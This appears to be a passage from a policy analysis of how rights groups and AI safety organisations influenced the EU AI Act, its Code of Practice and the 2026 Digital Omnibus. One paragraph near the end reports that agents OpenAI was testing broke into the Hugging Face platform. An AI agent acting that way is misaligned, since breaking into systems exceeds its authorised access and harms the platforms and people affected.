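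A fundamental rights impact assessment requires an organisation that wants to use a high-risk system (the Act calls it a deployer) to work out beforehand whom the system might harm and how. The Commission's proposal left deployers almost unregulated, so this demand started from nothing. Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) traces the idea to the Parliament's version and lists what the trilogue removed:

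- The duty now covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and systems for credit scoring or pricing certain insurance. Most private companies escape it.
- Deployers must say what they will do once a risk materialises, but don't have to prevent it.
- They no longer have to involve the people affected or the groups that represent them.

The coalition lost nearly everything it wanted on migration and national security. The joint verdict of April 2024 concluded that none of the bans meaningfully applies to migration. The high-risk list leaves out fingerprint scanners and tools that forecast migration, and the EU's large migration databases have until 2030 to comply. Some of these losses came late. During the trilogues, Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues* welcomed signs that negotiators would treat all biometric identification as high-risk, but the final list covers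 only remote identification. The Act also exempts any system that a public authority or company develops or uses solely for national security. ECNL's *Packed with loopholes* (2024) attributes this exemption to the last stage of the trilogues, but EU governments had already asked for it in their December 2022 position.

### Who raised protection and who lowered it

*The AI Act Roller Coaster* (Palmiotto, 2024) uses process tracing to follow fundamental rights through the whole legislative procedure, comparing what the Commission, the Council and the Parliament wanted before and during the trilogues. Palmiotto finds that the trilogues were the decisive stage and that the Parliament strengthened safeguards in general, but that the Council had the most influence on law enforcement, migration and national security. Palmiotto attributes the Council's influence to governments' reluctance to give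 up authority to the EU in areas they consider central to the state.

Leaked papers support the same conclusion. Journalists examined more than 100 documents, including records of the ambassadors' committee that prepares Council meetings. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* describes secret lobbying by France and other states for the surveillance and national security exemptions. Italy, Hungary, Sweden, Finland and four other states backed France, according to Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*. Governments did not write these papers for the public, so the papers are better evidence of what each government wanted than press releases are.

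The best single test is emotion recognition, software that claims to infer feelings from a face or voice. The Commission had not proposed to ban it, but the Parliament voted to ban it in schools, workplaces, policing and migration. Access Now's *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* reports that pressure from member states removed the bans in policing and migration. The technology, the scientific doubts about it and the campaigners were the same in all four settings, and only the user and the person being watched differed. Governments seem to have removed those two bans because interior ministries wanted the tool for themselves. Migrants' inability to vote could help explain the change for migration, but not for policing, since the police watch citizens too.

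Palmiotto's study compares institutions, so it doesn't show why the Parliament took the side it did. The coalition may have persuaded its members, or they may already have held similar views. Support in the Parliament seems to have grown over time. In 2021, 283 of its 705 members backed the campaign against biometric mass surveillance in a key vote, well short of a majority. Two years later the Parliament voted for the full ban. The coalition had been lobbying throughout, but ChatGPT had also made AI front-page news in the meantime.

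### What the groups claimed and what they thought of the result

The strongest evidence that campaigners changed the law comes from its first draft. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 contained no bans, and the Commission had dropped an earlier idea of a moratorium on facial recognition. Its proposal fourteen months later had an article on prohibited practices. In between, EDRi mobilised more than 60 human rights organisations, and 116 members of the Parliament wrote in support of its demand for red lines. EDRi's *From ‘trustworthy AI’ to curtailing harmful uses* reports that several Commission staff said, in public and in private, that the article would not exist without civil society. One member of Commissioner Margrethe Vestager's cabinet said of the groups' impact, "I would not have imagined this a year ago."

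The order of events fits the claim. The officials' remarks would be nearly conclusive if they had signed them, but EDRi is reporting compliments from unnamed people who had reason to be polite. Its other evidence is weaker. It found its own language in the draft, including "mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces", but others could have used that phrase independently. It also counted 25 press mentions, which measure attention rather than influence. Still, the Commission had little reason of its own to add bans to a law meant to encourage the use of AI, so the campaign probably helped put them there.

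By 2024 the same groups sounded disappointed. In their joint verdict, they took credit for the impact assessments and for making public authorities register the high-risk systems they use, and they welcomed new accessibility requirements. But they judged that the bans had loopholes large enough to legitimise some of the practices the bans were meant to stop. ECNL warned that the prohibitions were likely to become "empty declarations". It now gives a more positive account in *Integrating civic space safeguards in technology regulation in the EU*, which lists the bans on live facial recognition and predictive policing among the improvements that advocacy secured, though it mentions the exceptions.

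ECNL judged the Act against two different baselines. Compared with the Commission's proposal, the final Act is better for fundamental rights on impact assessments, registration and emotion recognition at work, but worse on national security. It also falls well short of the coalition's demands. An advocacy group will naturally compare the Act with the proposal when describing its achievements, and with its own demands when it wants lawmakers to do more.

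The groups did make some gains after the Act was adopted. The Commission prepared its guidelines on the bans through a quiet, technical process with no vote by ministers, and it gave outsiders only four weeks to comment. Even so, EDRi's *One year of the AI Act* credits the final version with putting fundamental rights first and closing a loophole over what counts as national security.

### The Digital Omnibus

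The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, reopened the law before its high-risk rules had begun to apply. The coalition's opposition began before the Omnibus process, in July 2025, when 43 associations asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act, as Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* reported. Later, 127 organisations and unions supported epicenter.works' *Joint Open Letter on European Digital Omnibus*. The letter with 41 signatories followed in April 2026. In June, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper it coordinated with ARTICLE 19, Access Now, Amnesty and five other groups, urged the Parliament to reject the deal.

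The groups objected to the procedure as well as the content. The Commission had consulted industry in what it called "reality checks" but produced no full impact assessment, and it had not yet appointed the Advisory Forum that might have commented. The groups feared that companies would learn to attack a law again when it was due to take effect.

The law passed easily. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March by 569 votes to 45, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release, and approved the final text in June by 423 to 57. Abstentions rose from 23 to 174, which suggests growing unease, but fewer than one in ten of those taking part in June followed the coalition's call to vote against the text.

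| Issue | What the coalition wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | Keep the original dates | Postponed |
| AI in machinery | Keep it under the AI Act's high-risk rules | Moved to the law on machinery |
| AI in other regulated products | Keep it under those rules | Kept |
| Systems a provider judges not to be high-risk | Keep full public registration | Registration kept, with less information |
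| Sensitive data used to check for bias | Keep narrow limits | Allowed for all AI systems, but only if strictly necessary |
| Rights bodies' access to documents | Direct access | Access through market surveillance authorities |
| Fundamental rights impact assessments | Keep | Kept, but deployers can reuse data protection assessments |

Companies that put a system on the market before the delayed deadline may avoid the high-risk duties altogether unless they later modify it substantially, so EDRi expects some to rush their systems out. The Omnibus also simplified paperwork for firms with up to 750 employees, on the grounds that they are small. The coalition replied that a company of that size can still build surveillance tools.

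The biggest fight was over industrial AI. The European People's Party wanted to take many regulated products, including medical devices and toys, out of the Act's common framework. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, had called the EU's rules a "corset" on industrial AI, and the talks broke down over the issue in the spring. His Social Democrat coalition partners urged their European colleagues to resist, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. In the end, only machinery was removed from the high-risk rules. Rights groups had also argued against the exemptions, but the Social Democrats were in a much better position to stop Merz because they were part of his government.

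The coalition's clearest defensive success concerned registration. The original Act lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk, even if it is used in a sensitive field such as hiring. The groups saw this as a victory for industry lobbyists, but the provider still had to enter the system in a public database. The Commission proposed to delete that duty. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* reports that 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals asked lawmakers in a joint letter to keep it. CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard* describes their best argument, which was that, according to the Commission's own staff paper, deleting the duty would save a company an average of €100, or about two and a half hours' work.

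Both the Council and the Parliament kept the duty before the trilogue began, but under the final text the public entry omits the countries where the system is on sale and the reasons for the exemption. It is hard to say how much the letter mattered. Governments also resisted the Commission on sensitive data. Poland, Austria, Portugal, Luxembourg and Latvia all asked for clearer or stronger limits, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI*, and Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the final text restored the strict necessity test that the Commission had wanted to relax. So governments that had fought for police exemptions in 2023 could still be cautious about companies' use of data in 2026.

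### The ban on AI-made sexual images

The Omnibus also added a ban to the Act that nobody had planned. In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok, and users began making sexual images of real women and girls. AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, estimated that users made at least 6,700 such images between 5 and 6 January alone. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) reports that in March the Commission confirmed that existing EU law, including the AI Act, did not ban systems able to produce such images.

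Several people have claimed the credit:

- Greens/EFA's *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU* calls the ban the group's own initiative and complains of having to push hard against conservatives.
- Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, an Irish member who was one of the Parliament's lead negotiators. But the lead members' first draft did not contain a ban, as Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* notes.
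- Ireland's AI minister said that her government and others had argued strongly for it, in the Law Society Gazette's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026).
- Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) attributes it to advocacy by child rights organisations. Its partners included the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States.

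The evidence best supports a combination of scandal and government pressure as the cause of the ban. France and Spain championed it in the Council, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole Omnibus package without it. The Council added the ban to its position on 10 March, and the main groups in the Parliament agreed to it the next day. Child protection groups had been calling for a global ban and had a proposal ready, which may have sped up the drafting, but four governments willing to hold up the Omnibus could probably have got a ban without them. The role of AI Forensics is clearer, because it supplied a number within days and then showed that users could bypass xAI's restrictions.

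The digital rights coalition did not lead this campaign and had doubts about the result. In its June paper, it called the harm severe but argued that the Commission should have used the Act's own procedure for reviewing bans, with proper consultation. It feared that vague terms would lead companies to remove legal material, including sex workers' content and sexual health information, and that developers might be liable when strangers misuse a general-purpose system. It also complained that the ban focused on identifiable people and body parts when the real issue is consent. That last objection is weak, because the wording quoted in Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, makes the offence depend on the absence of explicit consent. AI Forensics had signed the April letter asking the EU to reject the Omnibus, even though the Omnibus carried the ban its research had helped to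 justify.

### Why some demands succeeded

Public attention explains the outcome less well than it did with the GDPR. Facial recognition was the campaign's best-known issue and had its own European Citizens' Initiative petition, but the Parliament's full ban still failed. Most of the registration duty survived, though hardly anybody outside Brussels had heard of it. A scandal does seem to help a demand onto the agenda quickly, because without Grok, a law meant to simplify things would not have included a ban on sexual images.

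Keck and Sikkink's theory emphasises harm to identifiable people. The images case fits this very well, since the victims were identifiable and one company's product had obviously caused the harm. But people whom police arrest after a false face match are identifiable too, so this factor cannot explain why one demand did better than another in 2024. Support in the Parliament cannot explain it either, since the Parliament had backed major parts of all four demands.

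The coalitions' wins and losses differed in whether powerful governments wanted what the rule would restrict. Governments wanted surveillance tools for their police and borders, and Germany's chancellor wanted lighter rules for industry. No government had a use for nudification apps, and none had much to lose from requiring software companies to fill in a form. Busby's work on moral campaigns would also lead one to expect this pattern. The explanation rests on only a handful of outcomes, and it would be easy to find a government interest behind any defeat after the fact. The comparison between the four uses of emotion recognition is least open to that criticism.

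The Parliament was the easiest institution for campaigners to persuade but the least able to hold its position. The last trilogue settled 21 outstanding issues in 36 hours, according to Social Europe's *The AI Act*. Groups without allies in national interior ministries could not influence those negotiations, however good their amendments were.

### What the foreign members added

Access Now, Amnesty, ARTICLE 19 and Fair Trials probably gave the coalition more expertise and staff, but it is hard to find a clause that the EU would have left out without them. The best candidate is the public database of high-risk systems, which EDRi says partly answered Access Now's call for a register. But Amsterdam and Helsinki had set up public registers in 2020, so the Commission had examples inside the EU to copy. Fair Trials has a reasonable claim to credit for the campaign on predictive policing, during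 which the legislation went from no ban to a partial one. However, EDRi had raised the subject before the Commission published its proposal, and the two groups ran the campaign together.

The foreign groups' European partners made nearly all the same demands, so the record doesn't show how much influence each had. The coalition's success is also weak evidence of how a purely foreign campaign would do, because these groups had Brussels staff, European members and a European network, and most of what they asked for would protect people in Europe. Being foreign seems to have neither hurt nor helped them much.

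One of the coalition's demands did concern people outside the EU. It wanted the Act to stop EU companies from exporting systems banned at home, and to hold exported high-risk systems to the same standards as those sold in the EU. The final Act did neither, an omission that Amnesty's adviser on AI, Mher Hakobyan, singled out when negotiators announced their deal in December 2023. This was the demand on which international groups could most plausibly claim to speak for people whom no European government represents. A European company can still sell abroad a social scoring system that it could not sell in the EU, and the Omnibus did not change that.

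## How did foreign AI safety groups affect the EU's rules for general-purpose models?

The rights coalition worked mainly on how police, employers and public authorities use AI. Other organisations, several of them American, concentrated on the underlying models because they feared that a very capable model could cause a catastrophe no matter who used it. The most active was the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The Commission's 2021 proposal had almost nothing on general-purpose models, but the final Act has a chapter on them, which is a large change in the direction FLI wanted. EU governments began moving towards such rules six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few other groups were asking for them. But the demands FLI made largely on its own failed.

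### A small team in Brussels

FLI hired its first two EU staff in 2021, soon after the Commission published its proposal. They were Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, and Risto Uuk, an Estonian who had done research on trustworthy AI for the Commission. In *AMA*, an online question session in January 2022, they explained that they had chosen the AI Act because it was the first such law from a major regulator and could lead others to follow. They thought the biggest bottleneck was that so few people worked on their issues. They had already approached several governments, including France, which was then chairing the Council's talks.

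By late 2022 the team had three members, and Politico profiled it in an article that the Armenian site NEWS.am summarised. According to that account, FLI had influenced some of the most disputed parts of the Act and won arguments against Google and Microsoft. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the centre-right MEP Axel Voss, praised the team's legal and technical expertise but found it "sometimes a bit too worried about technology". Politico also suggested that lawmakers might be put off by Elon Musk's past donations and by FLI's ties to effective altruism, a movement popular among technology billionaires.

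FLI declared spending €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, including salaries and the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend*, which checked the figure against the declaration. Six people worked on it, equivalent to 3.25 full-time staff. The technology industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, roughly 340 times as much, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) lists Meta at €10 million and Microsoft and Apple at €7 million each. In 2026 the largest technology companies alone spent €73 million, according to Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million*.

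The industry totals cover every EU law that affects these companies, so the gap on AI is smaller than the ratio suggests. FLI's figure also dates from after negotiators had settled the Act. Many comparable groups give no figure because in September 2021 the EU stopped requiring non-commercial organisations to declare a lobbying budget. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) shows no declared costs for that American non-profit, which also works on AI safety. The group had the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists and seven high-level meetings with the Commission.

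FLI also publishes two of the most popular sources on the Act. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu looks official, but the Bundestag lobby register's *Future of Life Institute* (2026) entry lists it among FLI's own sites, and its contact page names FLI staff. Uuk leads the other, the EU AI Act Newsletter, which has over 50,000 subscribers. Both are useful for texts and dates, but neither is independent evidence of FLI's influence. Nor is FLI's *Risto Uuk* profile, which credits him with having "contributed to shaping the general-purpose AI and systemic risk provisions".

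### The drafts before ChatGPT

The Council's presidency, which passes to another national government every six months, chairs the talks on the Council's version of a law and writes the compromise drafts. Slovenia held the presidency in the second half of 2021 and added Article 52a, the first text in the negotiations to deal with "general purpose AI systems". The article largely exempted their developers, since selling such a system would not by itself bring a developer under the Act. The duties would fall on whoever gave the system a particular purpose.

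The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had been asking for the opposite since the Commission published its proposal. It warned in *Wired* that leaving these systems out would "allow increasingly transformative technologies to evade regulatory scrutiny", and repeated the line in its *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (2022). ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, made the more commercial argument that small European firms building products on someone else's model would have to meet the high-risk requirements themselves, and might find that impossible.

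France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the Slovenian approach in May. Its draft required developers of general-purpose AI to show appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to run a risk management system. In a paper from the same month, the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), FLI had asked for those things and more:

- compliance with the Act's article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and with the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible"
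- an assessment of how people might foreseeably misuse the system
- registration in the EU's public database
- a conformity assessment, meaning a check before sale that the product meets the law, carried out with an accredited outside body

The timing is consistent with FLI having influenced the French text. FLI had raised the issue before either draft existed, had contacted the French government by January, and held a workshop for parliamentary assistants shortly before the French text appeared. But it numbered its proposal Article 4a because it already knew that the French were considering moving the article there, so it may partly have been endorsing a plan that French officials already had for their own reasons. Several governments had also sent in comments on the Slovenian draft, and Voss had put a version of FLI's preferred definition into a draft opinion for a parliamentary committee.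 Any of these could have influenced the French. A drafter's account of where the wording came from would be much stronger evidence than the order of events.

The Council adopted its final position in December 2022 under the Czech presidency. It kept the principle that some high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to decide later how they would apply. It also contained the clause that Gebru and colleagues later attacked, which let developers avoid the requirements by ruling out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had sufficient reason to expect misuse. The Future of Life Institute's *Strengthening the European Union AI Act* lists an October civil society letter on these systems among its key documents. France had accepted the principle five months earlier, so the letter cannot explain that decision, but it may have helped keep the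 principle in the text.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* blames the weaker parts of the Council's position on American technology companies, which wanted the firms that use their models to bear responsibility. The group's earlier report, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), also describes a "last-ditch push" by the US government.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before ministers adopted the Council's position. ChatGPT therefore can't explain why the EU began to regulate general-purpose AI, but it explains much of why the Parliament went further. FLI's timing was better than that of the American privacy groups, whose letters on the GDPR arrived after the Commission had made its main choices.

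### ChatGPT and the Parliament

Members of the Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes their surprise at the popularity of ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In March, the two members leading the negotiations, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying as high-risk systems that write complex text without human oversight. Voss, whose adviser had praised FLI, objected that this would cover many activities that weren't risky at all.

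Companies responded with the heaviest lobbying of the year. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 67 meetings on AI between lobbyists and members of the Parliament in March. The American Chamber of Commerce held seven, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI held four each. From January to mid-October 2023, industry accounted for 185 of 277 meetings and civil society for about one in ten. Senior Commission officials held 84 of their 97 meetings on AI with industry and 12 with civil society. These counts rely on what officials chose to publish and on keywords in meeting titles, and they measure access, which does not always lead to influence.

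The Parliament's June 2023 position dropped the automatic high-risk label. It created a category of "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Their developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models such as ChatGPT would also have to summarise the copyrighted material they had trained on.

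Sources disagree over whether this was a retreat. Corporate Europe Observatory sees the lost label as a success for the lobbyists. In an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, Wang (2025) traces the process and argues that lawmakers made no substantial concession to American companies before June. Wang seems more accurate about the outcome, because the duties in the Parliament's text were stricter and more specific than those in the Council's. Voss's objections would explain the lost label without any lobbying, since Benifei and Tudorache needed votes from his party.

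In July, during the trilogues, Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, proposed combining parts of the Council's and Parliament's texts. They wanted one definition to cover both foundation models and generative AI, as the Council preferred, because with separate definitions a developer might block European firms from building on its model to stay out of the stricter class. They wanted the Parliament's duties to apply to everything that definition covered. They also wanted two requirements that were in neither text. Outside assessors would have to certify a system before sale, and developers would have to run "know your customer" checks like those in banking, asking clients what they meant to do with a model and cutting off those who misused it.

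The paper was 13 pages long. Meta sent governments 134 pages in the four-column format that the negotiators used, with Meta's wording for dozens of articles in the last column.

### The attempt to exempt models

By October 2023 negotiators were considering a top tier of "very capable foundation models", which independent auditors would check regularly. The Future Society estimated that about ten providers would fall into it. On 13 October, four days before the press reported the plan, Microsoft sent governments a new position paper that supported rules for only the most capable models. Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier.

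In November France, Germany and Italy went much further and proposed to leave foundation models out of the Act, relying on voluntary codes of conduct instead. The French government had drafted the first duties for these systems, but it now opposed binding ones because it had a company to protect. Mistral AI, founded in May 2023, had raised €105 million within four weeks. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Mistral opened a Brussels lobbying office that summer under Cédric O, a former digital minister close to President Macron. Fortune (2023) pointed to similar German support for Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch. On X, FLI's Swedish-American president, Max Tegmark, attacked O for lobbying on his old ministerial portfolio.

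The Future of Life Institute's public reply, *Protect the EU AI Act*, argued that developers make the decisions about data and design that determine how safe every later product is. It added that companies could ignore a voluntary code, as X had done when it left the EU's code on disinformation. The statement also cited the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 smaller firms and did not want them to carry duties that belonged to developers. Such an ally is very useful to an American non-profit, because governments defending a national start-up can't easily dismiss small European businesses.

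The Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the proposal, and the two sides settled on 8 December. The Act kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, with heavier ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The heavier duties include reducing the risks and protecting the model against theft. Developers could use a code of practice to show that they complied, so France, Germany and Italy got their code, but with legal duties behind it.

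Wang credits the softening of the rules after June to European start-ups, which succeeded where American companies with far larger budgets had failed. This fits what Kalyanpur and Newman found for the GDPR, where public attention hurt foreign companies most. Still, Mistral was less European than its supporters suggested. Its founders had worked for Google and Meta, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was a major investor. The Parliament's refusal to give way best explains why binding duties survived. FLI and its allies supplied arguments, but members had already voted for those duties in June, and ChatGPT had made dropping them embarrassing.

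### What FLI asked for and what it got

| FLI's demand | Who else wanted it | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose AI | France in 2022, then the Council and the Parliament | Yes |
| One definition, including foundation models and generative AI | The Council, broadly | Yes |
| No escape by excluding high-risk uses in the instructions | The Parliament, and Gebru and colleagues | Model duties apply regardless |
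| Full duties for every such system | The Council, in part | Heavier duties only for models with systemic risk |
| A new, independent EU body | The Parliament | An AI Office inside the Commission |
| Certification by outside assessors before sale | Nobody in full; the Parliament wanted independent experts involved | No |
| Know-your-customer checks | No EU institution, though Microsoft had proposed a version | No |

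The table as a whole would give FLI a middling score for preference attainment. The last two rows are more informative about its influence. Every demand that FLI won, fully or partly, had backing from at least one EU institution, and the two that no institution fully shared failed. By the summer of 2023, FLI was choosing among options that lawmakers had already drafted, and it could not add new ones.

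FLI's strongest claim to influence is therefore over the period before ChatGPT. When ChatGPT arrived, the Council already had a text that covered general-purpose AI, and FLI was one of the few groups that had asked for this. The Council's text may have made little difference to the final law, since the Parliament would very probably have written rules for ChatGPT in 2023 anyway. If so, FLI helped the EU reach the same decision a year earlier. FLI may also have affected the form of the rules, because lawmakers who start from a draft tend to amend it, but nobody has shown that it did.

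FLI also sought a wider ban on manipulation, though this drew less notice. The Commission had proposed to outlaw only "subliminal" techniques, which people can't consciously perceive. Brakel thought this left a loophole, and by late 2022 Tudorache was pushing for a wider ban. The final Act also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, but it doesn't count harm to society as well as to individuals, as FLI wanted. The evidence for FLI's influence is about as good here as for the model rules. In both cases, a small group made a specific request early and a lead negotiator took it up. But Politico's account doesn't establish where Tudorache got the idea for the wider ban.

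### Two views of what to fear

Fenner found a split between established digital rights groups and newer, US-based groups focused on existential risk. Fenner thinks one side's view of risk is likely to win, because Brussels offers civil society little room for influence.

While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the two camps mostly wanted the same things, despite a public quarrel. Both opposed exempting general-purpose models, and both wanted to stop developers from avoiding obligations through their instructions for use. In late March 2023, Timnit Gebru and three co-authors criticised an FLI open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, for dwelling on hypothetical future harms. About two weeks later, Gebru and colleagues published their brief on general-purpose AI, which asked the EU for much of what FLI wanted.

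FLI also relied heavily on ordinary harms to make its case. In its 2022 paper, it led with small firms' costs and evidence that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was biased against Muslims. It brought in weapons in its 2023 paper, alongside discrimination and disinformation. FLI had signed a 2021 statement by EDRi, and Brakel told the online forum that work on present and future harms could proceed together. FLI may have emphasised ordinary harms out of conviction or as a tactic, since lawmakers in 2022 were more likely to act on a biased chatbot than on a hypothetical catastrophe. Either way, the camps had little reason to compete while the question was whether to regulate models at all.

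The groups disagreed about testing. FLI wanted outside auditors to run models through a range of benchmarks, including tests for dangerous capabilities and possible use as weapons. The AI Now Institute, which led the brief, warned that endorsing narrow methods of evaluation could produce "a superficial checkbox exercise", and wanted wide consultation on methods first. Some campaigners distrusted the safety agenda itself. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that talk of existential risk gave companies access to politicians and distracted attention from harm that AI was already doing.

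### Writing the Code of Practice

The competition Fenner expected came after the law passed. The Act states its duties for models in general terms, and the Code of Practice spells them out. The Commission invited nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments, then appointed independent experts to write the code in four working groups.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award and had signed FLI's letter calling for a pause, chaired the group on technical measures against risk. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on risk assessment. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament working at Stanford, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. Nuria Oliver, a Spanish computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a German law professor, led the work on transparency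 and copyright. The vice-chairs included researchers from Stanford and from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford.

People from the safety field were therefore drafting the text rather than lobbying those who drafted it. Tallberg and colleagues would predict this, since the Commission needed people who knew how to test models and there were few of them. Bengio and the others served as individual experts rather than as representatives of FLI or any other group, so their own views may explain the text better than any group's lobbying does.

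The drafts show who gained. The early versions of late 2024 listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that developers could consider if they wished, along with other threats to rights and democracy. Four risks stayed compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
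- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

For rights groups this was a serious defeat, because the Act's definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights. The lawmakers who had negotiated the Act were angry too. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei and Artigas (2025) and other negotiators urged Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to reject any code that did not protect against systemic risks to "health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy". Carme Artigas had led the Council's side in the last trilogues. Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, reported the letter in the context of pressure from Washington.

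Companies had their own reasons to prefer the shorter list. The leading developers already tested for weapons and cyber risks under their own safety policies, so the four compulsory risks added less work than an open-ended duty to study discrimination would have. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, based on insiders' accounts and lobbying papers, argues that large technology companies had structural advantages from early in the process. For example, only providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google expressed doubts. In late April the US government wrote to the Commission that the draft had "flaws", repeating many of the industry's complaints. The Commission then missed its legal deadline of 2 May.

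Either safety experts or companies could therefore have caused the narrowing, and both may have preferred it. The drafts alone aren't enough to tell which group was responsible. Fenner's prediction fits this stage well but the previous one badly, perhaps because a code has to choose which risks every company must test for, while a law can name them all.

The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, restored part of what rights groups had lost. Developers must consider risks to fundamental rights and to society when identifying a model's systemic risks, though only the four named risks are always included. Safety groups got commitments from developers to write a safety framework, report to the AI Office on each model and use outside evaluators. The commitment to outside evaluation revived FLI's 2022 demand in a much weaker form, since a developer can skip it if its model is similar enough to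 one already shown to be safe or if it can't find a suitable evaluator. Developers also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

People from the AI safety field have continued to hold posts in the institutions since then. The Scientific Panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped build Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society. The Advisory Forum's non-commercial co-chair, by contrast, comes from CDT Europe, a rights group.

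### The letter of November 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules in August 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By mid-October, Euronews had described such incidents at American laboratories as the first test of the rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards.

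In November three groups wrote to the European Council, which brings together the heads of the EU's governments, to ask for full enforcement. They were The Future Society, the French safety centre CeSIA and Pour Demain, a think tank that began in Switzerland. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley, joined them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports three requests:

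1. The Commission should follow up its questions with every power it has, from its own evaluations to fines and removing a model from the market.
2. The EU should build the capacity to check what developers declare, such as how much computing power they used and how their models scored in tests.
3. Governments should back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

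The letter also argues that these measures would benefit European companies. The Commission asked its first questions before the letter, so the letter can't have prompted them. Whether the Commission goes beyond asking questions would be a fair test of the letter's influence, but the incidents themselves would be a strong alternative explanation for any further action. The American midterm elections would be another, since the newsletter also reports that EU officials expect a weakened President Trump to be less able to resist global rules on AI.

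Rights groups and safety groups now focus on different rules. Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which rights and consumer groups sent in the spring, defended the high-risk rules against the Digital Omnibus. The safety groups' letter is about frontier models, and the Omnibus left the rules for those models in force. So rights groups are still commenting on a draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments, which become mandatory in December 2027, while safety groups argue about fines. The second request in the safety groups' letter also revives FLI's unsuccessful 2023 demand for certification by outside assessors. Without such certification, the regulator depends largely on what developers say about their own models.

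## Did the GDPR spread to companies and countries outside the EU?

When American consumer groups backed the GDPR in 2012, they predicted that it would benefit consumers around the world. Google and Facebook extended their new privacy policies to everyone, but most American websites that gave Europeans stronger rights in 2018 did not give Americans all of those rights. Many governments passed similar laws, though often for their own reasons.

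### When companies should apply EU rules everywhere

Bradford's theory predicts when the de facto Brussels Effect will occur. Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests*, set out its five conditions:

1. Market size: companies would rather comply than leave. The EU's economy was worth $18.7 trillion in 2018, eleven times Canada's.
2. Regulatory capacity: the regulator has the expertise and legal authority to enforce its rules.
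3. Strict standards: the regulator prefers demanding rules and will enforce them, so companies expect violations to be expensive.
4. Inelastic targets: the rules attach to something that can't move. The GDPR protects people in the EU, so a company can't escape it by moving its servers to Texas.
5. Non-divisibility: it is costly to make one version of a product for the EU and another for everyone else.

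The EU met most of these conditions before the GDPR, but it fell short on the third because national maximum fines were low. Spain's maximum was €600,000 and Britain's was £500,000, which the British regulator imposed only once, on Facebook. The GDPR's far higher limit let the EU meet the third condition.

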